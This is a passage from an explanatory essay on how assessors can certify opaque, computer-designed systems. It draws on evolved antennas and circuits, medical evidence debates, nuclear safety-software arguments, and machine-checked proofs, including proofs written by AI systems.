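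Some defenders of relying on tests and experience are more cautious about action than about belief. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can accept the warning and say they put safety first. Similarly, a trustworthy estimate of how often a system fails would not settle whether that rate is low enough to certify it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of these arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

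Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are responsible for their use of MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how the machines work. The comparison with opaque designs is weaker than it looks, because an assessor could ask the manufacturer's physicists how a scanner works but would have nobody to ask about an opaque design.

### An antenna and some radio chips

Engineers have accepted some designs on measured performance even though no person had worked out their shape. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission needed antennas for three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing 25 kilograms when fuelled. A contractor designed one antenna by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how a group that included engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center used a computer to search for another.

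The search used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidates, keeps the better ones and repeats. Each candidate was a list of building instructions, such as "add a wire of this length" or "turn by this angle". A simulator calculated how the resulting antenna would radiate, and the program penalised weak signals in the directions that mattered and power reflected back towards the transmitter. "We told the computer program what performance the antenna should have," said Jason Lohn of NASA, in a statement carried by SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna*.

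While engineers were putting the first result through flight-qualification tests, NASA changed the satellites' orbit. The antenna now had to cover directions in which its four symmetrical arms sent no signal, including straight up. The group altered the scoring, limited the search to a single unbranched wire and had a new antenna within a month. Measurements in a radio-absorbing chamber at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center confirmed that it met the requirements. It went into orbit on 22 March 2006 as the first computer-evolved hardware in space. On a mock-up of the satellite, a pair of evolved antennas had reached 93 percent efficiency, compared with 38 percent for a pair of the contractor's.

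Nobody had to justify each kink in the wire, but the engineers understood much that was relevant to the decision. The laws of electromagnetism are settled, and a simulator can apply them to a bent wire as well as to a straight one. An antenna also has no memory or hidden modes, and its response changes smoothly with angle and frequency, so measurements a few degrees apart are unlikely to miss much. If the antenna had failed, NASA would have lost data, but nobody would have died.

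Radio chips are a harder case, because the metal patterns on them interact in ways that engineers find difficult to picture. In late 2024 a team from Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method for designing these chips automatically. According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, a neural network learned to predict a pattern's electrical behaviour, and an evolutionary algorithm used the predictions to search for patterns that performed well. The team manufactured a handful of the designs, and they worked. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said Kaushik Sengupta, who led the research, as quoted in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. Sengupta has since compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes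 and beat human ones* reports that the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency.

Other groups have done similar work. In May 2026 USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* described algorithm-designed power amplifiers for the frequencies that car radar uses. Harvard SEAS's *Algorithm-designed photonic circuits beyond human intuition* describes components about 500 times smaller than conventional ones, for chips that carry light instead of electric current. Princeton now leads a programme, with a grant of nearly $10 million, to automate the design of radio chips. *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (Princeton University, 2025) lists self-driving cars among the uses, so chips designed this way could end up in equipment that lives depend on.

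The evidence for these designs so far is that prototypes perform well when engineers measure them. Certification would also need evidence that every copy works in heat and cold, when new and when old, and beside whatever else is on the circuit board. An experiment from the 1990s shows why this has to be checked.

### Thompson's circuit

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented a circuit that no person had designed, and he explained how it came about in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997). The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections a user can set from a computer. It had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by giving a steady output of 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed it 100 cells and no clock, the regular pulse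 that digital circuits use to keep time. Each cell reacts within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task impossible.

An evolutionary algorithm began with 50 random settings of the cells. It loaded each onto the real chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone and scored it on the difference in output. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit behaved perfectly, and Thompson continued the search to 5,000. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

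Thompson then held cells at fixed values to see which mattered, and only 32 did. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. One cell's output was not connected to anything, but the circuit degraded severely without that cell. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the shared power supply or stray electromagnetic effects. An engineer reading the wiring diagram would have taken them for spare cells and might have broken the circuit by reusing them.

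The circuit had also adapted to its surroundings. During the search, the chip's temperature had stayed within about five degrees of 31°C, and in that range the circuit worked perfectly. Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, and both times the output began to flicker on one of the tones. When he loaded the design into another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. It also did worse on another chip of the same model.

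The same thing has happened on hardware made since the 1990s. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved a circuit on a modern chip to produce pulses at a set rate, and it reached the maximum score. They then copied it to three more chips of the same make and model. On two it produced nothing, and on the third it pulsed at a quite different rate. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the pulse rate by several orders of magnitude, until the output stopped. A simple oscillator that the researchers laid out by hand ran on all four chips they tried, at rates within about 6 percent of one another.

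This is a serious objection for an assessor. Both evolved circuits passed the test their makers had set, and both depended on something the test held constant. Someone who had designed the tone circuit would have known how it kept time and could have warned that it would drift with temperature. A certificate based only on the laboratory results would have covered the circuit in one corner of one chip at mild temperatures.

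### What wider testing assumes

People who would rely on tests can fairly reply that tests revealed all of these faults. Thompson used a light bulb to find the dependence on temperature, without knowing how the circuit worked. He also proposed to include the variation in the search itself, by scoring each candidate on about ten chips from separate manufacturing batches, held at different temperatures and run at different supply voltages. A design that relied on the quirks of one chip would lose to one that did not. The early signs were encouraging, since the circuit that lost 7 percent in its new region recovered fully after only 100 more generations there. Thompson still wrote that "success is not certain", because no one could expose the circuits to every combination of conditions.

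This reply works only if somebody can list the conditions that matter. Temperature was easy to list because every electronics engineer knows that silicon changes with heat. That knowledge is also understanding, though of silicon in general rather than the particular circuit. Researchers rely on the same kind of background knowledge when they decide whom to recruit for a drug trial and what to measure. The list will be less complete for a component that responds to the open world, such as one that recognises pedestrians.

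It also assumes that the number of combinations stays manageable. Thompson's plan might involve ten chips, five temperatures and three voltages, which makes 150 settings. At the five seconds that each of his tests took, testing one circuit would take twelve and a half minutes. Adding seven more conditions with five levels each, such as humidity, age or radio interference, would make nearly 12 million settings, which would take the same equipment almost two years. Testers therefore test only a sample of the settings, which is safe only if the design behaves much the same between the tested points as it does at them. Antennas meet this condition, and Thompson's circuit mostly did too, because warming or cooling it shifted the frequency at which its output changed over. Software often does not, as the altitude threshold showed, and it would be rash to assume that a neural network does.

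Testing for long enough is harder still. Some circuits run normally for a long while and then switch to a different mode of behaviour with no outside cause, which a test lasting seconds cannot detect. When the permitted failure rate is very low, the test time needed for statistical confidence is discouragingly long. Engineers who later probed Thompson's circuit never fully worked out how it measured the length of a pulse, but they did establish that every high half of the input wave forces the whole circuit back to the same fixed state. Nothing can build up inside it from one cycle to the next, so a sudden change after months of good behaviour is very unlikely. This reassurance came from examining the inside of the circuit, but it did not require understanding the rest of it.

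## The case for requiring both kinds of evidence

Thompson's tone circuit passed its tests but became unreliable when he warmed the chip. Knowing how the circuit kept time would have warned of this failure. There was a persuasive explanation of why the heart drugs should save lives, and it took a controlled trial to show that they killed patients instead. Some philosophers of medicine conclude that a claim about cause and effect needs both kinds of evidence, and Britain's nuclear regulators ask for something similar before they accept safety software.

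### The Russo-Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson (2007) make the philosophical version of this case in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. They hold that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism linking them can account for the correlation.

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives the first condition an exact sense. Let A be the cause, B the effect and C the potential confounders, which are factors such as age or wealth that might influence both. A and B are suitably correlated if

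P(B, given A and C) ≠ P(B, given C).

Showing that A causes B normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. For the correlation, exposure to A must change the chance of B even among people who are alike in every plausible confounder. A mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce the effect, as the heart's chambers and valves pump blood. The requirement has exceptions because a cause can be an absence, such as a failure to treat, and no physical process can run from an absence to an effect.

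Correlation matters because one mechanism can counteract another. Exercise burns calories, but it also increases appetite. Someone who understood the first process perfectly still couldn't say whether exercise makes people thinner without comparing people who exercise more with people who exercise less. Relying on a known mechanism can be an expensive mistake, as the drug dalcetrapib shows. Early trials found that it raised HDL, a form of cholesterol that is plentiful in people with little heart disease, and slightly reduced the deposits in patients' arteries. But investigators stopped a large trial in May 2012 because the patients taking it had no fewer heart attacks or other cardiovascular problems than those on placebo.

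Evidence of mechanism matters because many correlations aren't causal. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have risen together for unrelated reasons. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances and exposures by whether they cause cancer, had two large studies linking the heaviest mobile phone use to certain cancers, but only weak evidence of how phones could cause them. It judged chance or bias the more likely explanation and left the question open.

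Knowledge of the mechanism also helps researchers decide whether a result will hold in a new setting. IARC concluded that benzo[a]pyrene causes cancer in people, even though nobody had measured people's exposure to it along with their cancers. The chemical caused cancer in animals, and researchers had excellent evidence that the same process occurs in humans. IARC declined to draw that conclusion about d-limonene, which causes cancer in male rats, because the damage depends on a protein that only male rats have.

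Such judgments can go wrong. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating for DEHP, a chemical that causes liver tumours in rats and mice, because the process that produced the tumours seemed irrelevant to humans. By 2011 researchers had found other pathways, some of which operate in humans, and the agency raised the rating again.

Clarke, Gillies and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy*, compare combining the two kinds of evidence to reinforcing concrete with steel. Concrete resists compression but cracks under tension, steel resists tension, and together they are stronger than either alone.

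### Streptomycin

Their main example is one of the first randomised trials in medicine. In January 1947 Britain's Medical Research Council began recruiting young adults with severe tuberculosis in both lungs. It assigned 55 at random to bed rest with the new antibiotic streptomycin and 52 to bed rest alone, the standard treatment.

| Outcome | Streptomycin and bed rest | Bed rest alone |
|---|---|---|
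| Considerable improvement on X-ray at six months | 51% | 8% |
| Dead at six months | 7% | 27% |
| Dead at five years | 58% | 67% |

The results at six months look decisive, but by five years many of the patients who improved at first had relapsed, so the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers suspected this well before five years had passed. Penicillin could kill the bacteria it attacked in a week or two, but streptomycin took months, long enough for resistant strains to evolve and multiply. The trial team therefore tested bacteria from the patients in the laboratory. By the end of the second month, 63 percent of the treated patients they examined had developed resistant strains. The council's 1948 report described the drug's limitations as well as its benefit.

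The same evidence suggested that if resistant bacteria are rare at the start, a second drug might kill them before they multiply. The council's next trial compared streptomycin, a drug called PAS, and the two together. After six months, among patients who still had detectable bacteria, 89 percent of those on both drugs carried only strains that streptomycin could kill, compared with 21 percent of those on streptomycin alone.

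Clarke and colleagues present the case as support for the thesis, but it supports one part better than the other. The first trial was enough to show that streptomycin helps for six months, and following the patients for longer would have revealed the relapses without any laboratory work. With the mechanistic evidence, the researchers were warned of the relapses years earlier and knew what to try next. That evidence was valuable for extending a result beyond the test period, which an assessor also has to do.

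### Howick, Broadbent and the replies

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) denies that researchers need both kinds of evidence. Besides aspirin, he cites general anaesthesia, which doctors still cannot fully explain, and the implanted electrodes that suppress tremors in Parkinson's disease. He argues that doctors accepted these treatments because comparisons between patients showed that they work.

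Proponents reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, whatever its details, and that trials can supply that evidence. Williamson sets out the inference as a process of elimination. Suppose enough independent, well-run studies agree on a large association between A and B. Suppose too that the researchers didn't pick the result out of dozens of measured outcomes, that A and B weren't merely rising together over time, and that no well-confirmed theory rules out a link. The remaining explanations are that A causes B or that B causes A. The order of events usually settles which, but either way a mechanism must connect them.

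Howick had heard a version of this reply in correspondence and found it circular, since it infers the mechanism from the effect the mechanism was supposed to support. Williamson says that studies rarely meet all the conditions in practice, so evidence from outside the trials usually matters. Still, the reply weakens the thesis, because a regulator with very good trials could satisfy the thesis while knowing nothing specific about how a drug works.

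Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for the thesis, because both kinds of evidence agreed and were still misleading. One study followed 2,656 women who took oestrogen and 3,437 who did not for ten years or more, and the women taking it seemed less likely to die of anything except cancer. There was also a plausible mechanism, since oestrogen appeared to lower blood fats, widen blood vessels and make clots less likely. Doctors prescribed it widely. In 2002 a randomised trial suggested that women taking the hormones were more likely to die of several conditions, including heart disease, which the treatment was supposed to prevent. Howick reports that researchers on the earlier studies had noticed that women not taking hormones were also more likely to be murdered. The two groups must have differed in other ways, since hormones don't prevent murder.

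A defender can rightly say that the correlation had never been properly established, because confounders remained. But doctors at the time had two lines of evidence pointing the same way and took each as confirming the other. Howick concludes that the quality of evidence protects against error better than its variety. He still gives mechanisms some weight. Radiotherapy shrinks large goitres that press on the windpipe, and a wider airway makes breathing easier, so he thinks doctors hardly needed the trial that confirmed the benefit.

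Alex Broadbent objects in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) that mechanism is "a good goal, but a lousy method". In the 1840s the Viennese doctor Ignaz Semmelweis showed that deaths from childbed fever fell when medical staff disinfected their hands, but many colleagues rejected his conclusion because they could not see how it could be true. Germ theory came decades later. Broadbent argues that the thesis has little bearing on method if it only describes how doctors behave, and that if it is a rule for how they ought to behave, it implies that Semmelweis's colleagues were right.

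The weaker reading of the thesis avoids the worst of this problem, since strong enough results from disinfection would themselves show that some mechanism existed. But it is also less useful for assessing machines. Assessors already know that some mechanism connects the inputs of a flight computer or a neural network to its outputs, but they still need to find out whether the machine will behave as well in conditions that nobody has tested.

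For that purpose the argument about transfer matters most, and it doesn't always require a full explanation. Williamson requires evidence that the mechanism in the new setting resembles the one in the old, but he accepts that large parts of both can remain unexplained if there is good reason to think they match. Digital copies of a neural network easily meet this condition because every car in a fleet can run exactly the same network, whereas Thompson's circuit did not because it was tied to one chip. The roads may still differ, so the assessor must judge which new scenes resemble the old ones. Howick and Aronson point out a related circularity, that knowing two settings are alike in the relevant ways may already require knowing how the cause acts in the second. They conclude that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of transfer but nothing can entirely solve it.

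### Grading an explanation

If bad mechanistic evidence is worse than none, assessors need a way to tell good from bad. Medicine has detailed scales for ranking trials, but the 2011 ranking from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts "mechanism-based reasoning" on its bottom level without distinguishing strong examples from weak ones.

Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms in Medicine* (2018), propose a procedure for rating evidence of a mechanism. Reviewers first break a broad claim, such as "this drug prevents heart attacks by some mechanism", into specific steps that researchers could check. They search the literature for evidence for and against each step. They then judge each study on its methods, how well the researchers carried them out, and whether the results are stable. They combine these judgments into a rating for the whole mechanism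 and give the correlation a separate rating. The causal claim can be no better established than the weaker of the two ratings allows.

Reviewers who follow this procedure can see a gap in the middle of the chain. For the arrhythmia drugs, they would have found excellent evidence that the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats and almost none that suppressing those beats saved lives. But the ratings still depend on expert judgment, and reviewers can grade only the steps they have thought of. Dalcetrapib failed despite evidence at several steps.

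Requiring both kinds of evidence is useful even where trials are plentiful. *The use of evidence of mechanisms in drug approval* (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018) argues that regulators already depend on mechanistic evidence to set doses, judge manufacturing quality and anticipate harms. The previous section therefore oversimplified drug approval by describing it as relying only on behavioural evidence.

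### When patients are too few for a trial

Some genetic diseases have only a handful of known patients, and a few mutations may occur in only one family, so randomised trials are impossible. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a life-threatening enzyme deficiency with a gene-editing therapy designed for his own mutation. That November, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* how the agency might approve such treatments. They called this the plausible mechanism pathway and, according to Ropes & Gray's *Rare Disease in Focus at FDA* (2026), listed five characteristics a therapy should have.

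The FDA followed with draft guidance on 23 February 2026, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), which applies mainly to gene-editing and RNA-based therapies. According to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026), a manufacturer must identify the specific abnormality, show that it is clearly connected to the disease, and aim the therapy at that abnormality or at the biological process closest to it. PharmTech's *Impacts of FDA's Plausible Mechanism Framework for Ultra-Rare Disease Therapies* (2026) reports that the manufacturer must also confirm that the therapy reached or edited its target, and compare treated patients with good records of how the disease progresses without treatment.

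McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies* (2026) reports that the FDA says in its draft that it is not creating a new approval pathway and that the existing legal standards still apply. The law still requires substantial evidence of effectiveness, but the framework changes what can count towards it. A small amount of behavioural evidence can carry more weight when the mechanism is strong.

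Williamson defends the same reasoning with an older example. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to put enough oxygen into their blood. In early non-randomised studies, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body raised their survival from about 20 percent to about 80 percent. Doctors knew how the machine helped, and the effect was too large for differences between patients to explain easily. Researchers nevertheless ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson argues that the mechanism and the large effect had already established that the treatment worked.

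The argument weakens when the effect is modest or the disease fluctuates, because a patient who improves might have improved anyway. Rare harms are also easy to miss. If a therapy seriously injured one patient in fifty, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of the first five patients was injured. Confirming that an edit has taken place resembles confirming that a drug has suppressed extra heartbeats. But the cause of a single-gene disease is usually far better established than the cause of sudden death after a heart attack, and the FDA's restriction to known biological causes depends on that difference.

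### Two legs for reactor software

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expects two lines of support for computer-based safety systems, though it divides the evidence differently. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory Expectations for Justification of COTS Devices in the UK*, quotes the relevant principle, ESS.27, as calling for a "multi-legged" justification. The first leg, production excellence, requires showing that the developers did excellent work at every stage from specification to commissioning. The second, independent confidence-building measures, requires people other than the producers to assess the system by different methods.

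The approach developed around Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk that began operating in the 1990s. Its primary protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, runs on computers. The system acts when at least two of its four separate monitoring channels call for it, and a secondary system that doesn't rely on computers backs it up. The nuclear inspectorate, a predecessor of ONR, refused to let the primary system operate until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case for its software. Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the parliamentary record of a minister's answer in 1991, lists the inspectors' requirements as proof of excellent production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing.

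Westinghouse, the supplier, had written the software before much of the independent work began. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one large part of that work, in which analysts used the MALPAS tools to examine the code mathematically without running it. Nuclear Electric's engineers also checked that the instructions in the system's memory chips were equivalent to the source code the analysts had studied, because a fault introduced in translating the code could have made the analysis irrelevant.

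Statistical tests of the finished system supplied behavioural evidence. In these tests, engineers simulate reactor faults at random, with each kind appearing about as often as it would in service, and feed the resulting signals to the real equipment. They compare its response with the correct one. If the simulation is realistic and the engineers judge the responses correctly, they can use the number of failures to estimate how often the system would fail when called on. Confidence from the other kind of evidence can reduce the number of tests required.

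The method remained in use after Sizewell was built. Gough and Kuball (2014) report using statistical testing on a large replacement computer system at the Dungeness B power station, and EDF and AREVA (2012) included it in the safety report for a new reactor design.

The two legs don't correspond neatly to behaviour and mechanism. The first, production excellence, is evidence about process. The second can contain many kinds of evidence. Slides by Kuball (2024), of EDF Energy, on commercially available devices list static analysis and black-box testing among the options, but also certificates, the supplier's pedigree and records of earlier use. An applicant who chose badly could fill both legs mainly with evidence that people had been careful. At Sizewell the second leg was strong because it combined analysis of the code with tests of the system. A neural network's code reveals so little that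 testing would have to provide most of the evidence.

### When a second leg helps

Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, ask whether having two different arguments works like having two different programs, each ready to catch the other's mistakes. The basic arithmetic is

P(both mislead) = P(first misleads) × P(second misleads, given that the first does).

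The benefit of requiring both arguments depends on what weaknesses they share. Suppose each misleads one time in 20. If their weaknesses are unrelated, both mislead one time in 400. If the second misleads in half the cases where the first does, both mislead one time in 40, so adding the second argument only halves the risk of being misled.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims*, analysed a safety argument for an idealised safety system, with one leg based on testing and another on verification, which here means checking the program against its specification. They used a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of uncertain facts depend on one another. In one reasonably plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. In others, adding a second leg lowered confidence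 even though its evidence was entirely favourable.

The reversal occurs because both legs rely on the same assumption. Testers judge each response against an answer key, which they usually write from the specification. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the claim is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and verification has already succeeded. The assessor still considers three possibilities. Testers then run 4,600 simulated demands and record no failures.

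| Possibility | Belief before the tests | Chance of a clean result | Belief after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification right, claim true | 90% | 10% | 64% |
| Specification right, claim false | 5% | almost none | almost none |
| Specification wrong, claim false | 5% | 100% | 36% |

1. In the first row, the assessor expects a system that satisfies the claim to fail about once in 2,000 demands. The chance that it gets through 4,600 without failing is (1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁶⁰⁰, or about 10 percent.
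2. In the second row, the system fails perhaps once in 200 demands, so the tests would almost certainly expose it.
3. In the third row, the answer key contains the same mistake as the specification. It marks dangerous responses as correct, so the result is clean however badly the system behaves.
4. Multiplying belief by chance gives 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 for the first row and 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for the third. The first row's share of the total is 0.09 ÷ 0.14, or 64 percent.

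After the system passed every test, the assessor's confidence in the claim fell from 90 to 64 percent. A clean result was unlikely if the system was merely adequate and the answer key was sound, but certain if the answer key was faulty. The assessor therefore became more suspicious of the specification, and a wrong specification would also undermine the earlier verification.

The outcome depends on how often the assessor expected a system that satisfies the claim to fail. If the assessor had expected only one failure in 100,000 demands, a clean result would have been 96 percent likely in the first row, and the same tests would have raised confidence to nearly 95 percent. In both cases, an answer key written independently by people who worked from the physics of the reactor instead of the software specification could help, because it would have a good chance of exposing the third possibility.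 This is a strong reason for the British insistence that the second leg use different methods from those used in production.

Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether experts judging real systems would run into such reversals. The probabilities in their model are judgments, and few assessors could say how surprised they should be by a clean result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a simpler calculation of confidence, based on how an argument breaks its main claim into smaller ones. With any such calculation, someone still has to notice when two pieces of evidence rest on the same assumption. The spoiler logic at Warsaw would have passed both a mathematical check and a long run of tests if the people responsible for each had taken their definition of "on the ground" from the same requirement.

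## The case for machine-checked proofs and simple safety monitors

Some computer scientists and control engineers think an assessor can certify a complex design without understanding how it works, as long as the assessor understands something smaller that keeps it safe. This could be a specification and a simple program that checks a mathematical proof that the design meets the specification. It could also be a monitor that watches the complex component in operation and takes control away before it can do harm.

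### From specification to checked proof

The altitude unit described earlier, which must switch on above 2,500 feet, is simple enough to show each step.

1. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, where each statement has exactly one meaning: for every altitude h, the unit is on if and only if h > 2,500.
2. A programmer writes the implementation and makes the mistake of switching on when h ≥ 2,500. A mathematical definition of the programming language turns that code into a statement about h.
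3. Someone tries to prove that the two conditions agree for every h. Below 2,500 both are false, and above it both are true. At exactly 2,500 the code's condition is true and the specification's is false, so no proof exists.
4. A proof checker, which accepts a step only if one of a short list of logical rules permits it, rejects any supposed proof. Once the programmer corrects the comparison, a valid proof exists and the checker accepts it.

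Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every altitude, including those nobody thought to try.

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one by machine is routine, so an assessor doesn't have to read the proof or trust its author. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, applies this to proofs by AI systems: "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker will reject an invalid proof. The specification, the mathematical model of the hardware, and the checker itself must still be right. Together they are called the trusted computing base.

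A proof can establish Correctness, one of the FAA group's three overarching properties, almost as well as Holloway's infallible oracle could. People still have to judge Intent, another of the three, which is whether the requirements are the right ones.

### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the part of the system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that the C code always behaves as its specification describes. According to the seL4 project, this rules out classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The work took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

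The proof also rests on assumptions about the hardware, the code that starts the machine, and some assembly code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* presents this list as an advantage, because people can concentrate their scrutiny on a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, acknowledges, for example, that the proof that secrets do not leak does not cover an attacker who infers them from how long operations take.

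CompCert is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions, with a proof that the instructions do what the C program specifies. Researchers at the University of Utah tested it against other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011). Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, and they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If two compiled versions of a program gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong.

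"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes a three-year project that reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In CompCert, the project found wrong-code errors only in parts the proof did not cover. After CompCert's developers fixed these, tests using about six years of processor time found no more in the version then under development. One problem came from the model of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. This is good behavioural evidence that proof works, and the remaining errors were where one would expect them, given what the proof assumed.

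Aviation has accepted proof as a means of compliance since December 2011, when RTCA published DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. Applicants may use mathematical analysis to meet some objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests. The method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it might not, and the applicant must justify each assumption. When proof replaces tests, there is no test coverage of the code to measure, so the applicant must instead show that the analysis covers every requirement, that the requirements are complete, and that the code contains nothing unintended. Some tests on the actual hardware are still required, because a proof concerns a model of the machine. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual software units with proofs on the A380, under the older DO-178B.

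### Proofs written by AI

Proving a small kernel correct took twenty person-years, too much work for most projects, but AI systems have sharply reduced the human effort. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (February 2026) described how researchers used Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, to prove part of a compiler correct with high-level human guidance. By July an AI agent had proved all 4,257 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that share memory. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) reports that it did so without human help.

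AI agents then verified xv6, a small teaching kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that this work exposed 11 bugs in the kernel and one in the processor model. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described proofs of security properties for 123 widely used open-source libraries. In November, Google DeepMind published *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), which includes proofs about the code of the messaging service Signal.

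| Software | Author of the proof | Lines of proof | Examples of what the proof leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | People | 200,000 | Timing of operations, start-up code, hardware faults |
| xv6 kernel | AI agents | 1.6 million | Whether every program keeps making progress; leaks between programs |
| 123 open-source libraries | Claude | 180 million | Ways of calling a library that the test program does not use |
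| Signal's code | AI agents | 6.5 million | Functions beyond one-to-one sessions and messages |

The library proofs allow a direct comparison with testing. Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzz testing these libraries, feeding them enormous numbers of generated inputs to see whether any caused a crash. Anthropic turned the small programs that run those tests into specifications. While trying to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a crash, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Because the specifications come from test programs, the proofs cover only the calls those programs make. *Pre-QED* (2026) raises doubts about whether programs written for fuzzing suit this purpose.

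Even if nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof, somebody has to read the specifications. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which is one line for every 250 lines of proof but about three times the length of seL4's C code. An assessor who took those lines on trust would understand little about what the proofs establish. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), whose company sells verification services, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce.

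### A proof that came before its explanation

In October 2026 mathematicians went through something close to what this position asks of assessors. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, one must set switches to satisfy a list of rules that each mention three of them. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, said that the worst-case time needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of switches. OpenAI's AI system refuted it, and the company published a proof checked in Lean, a language and checker for mathematics.

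Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, found the first version of the AI's argument completely unreadable, so he and his colleagues helped produce a clearer one before publication, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Two days after the announcement, the theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a proof written to be simple, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's for understanding the result. The machine-checked proof gave people good reason to accept the result, and the simpler versions then helped them understand why it was true.

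In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the formal statement that Lean had checked, rather than the proof. An assessor cannot delegate this part of the work. He found that the statement correctly expressed the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound than the paper's. He also calculated that the algorithm does no better than trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules, far more than any computer could store. The theorem is true, but it does not provide a faster program in practice.

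### When the checker is wrong

The checker is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with help from AI, and Lean accepted it because the proof exploited an error in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof. A second, independently written checker, nanoda, accepted it too.

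De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two checkers had unrelated bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, but a week-old version accepted the proof. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the formal report. De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checking still works if people keep both programs up to date. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed and knows of no case in which a second checker caught a false proof that the first had accepted.

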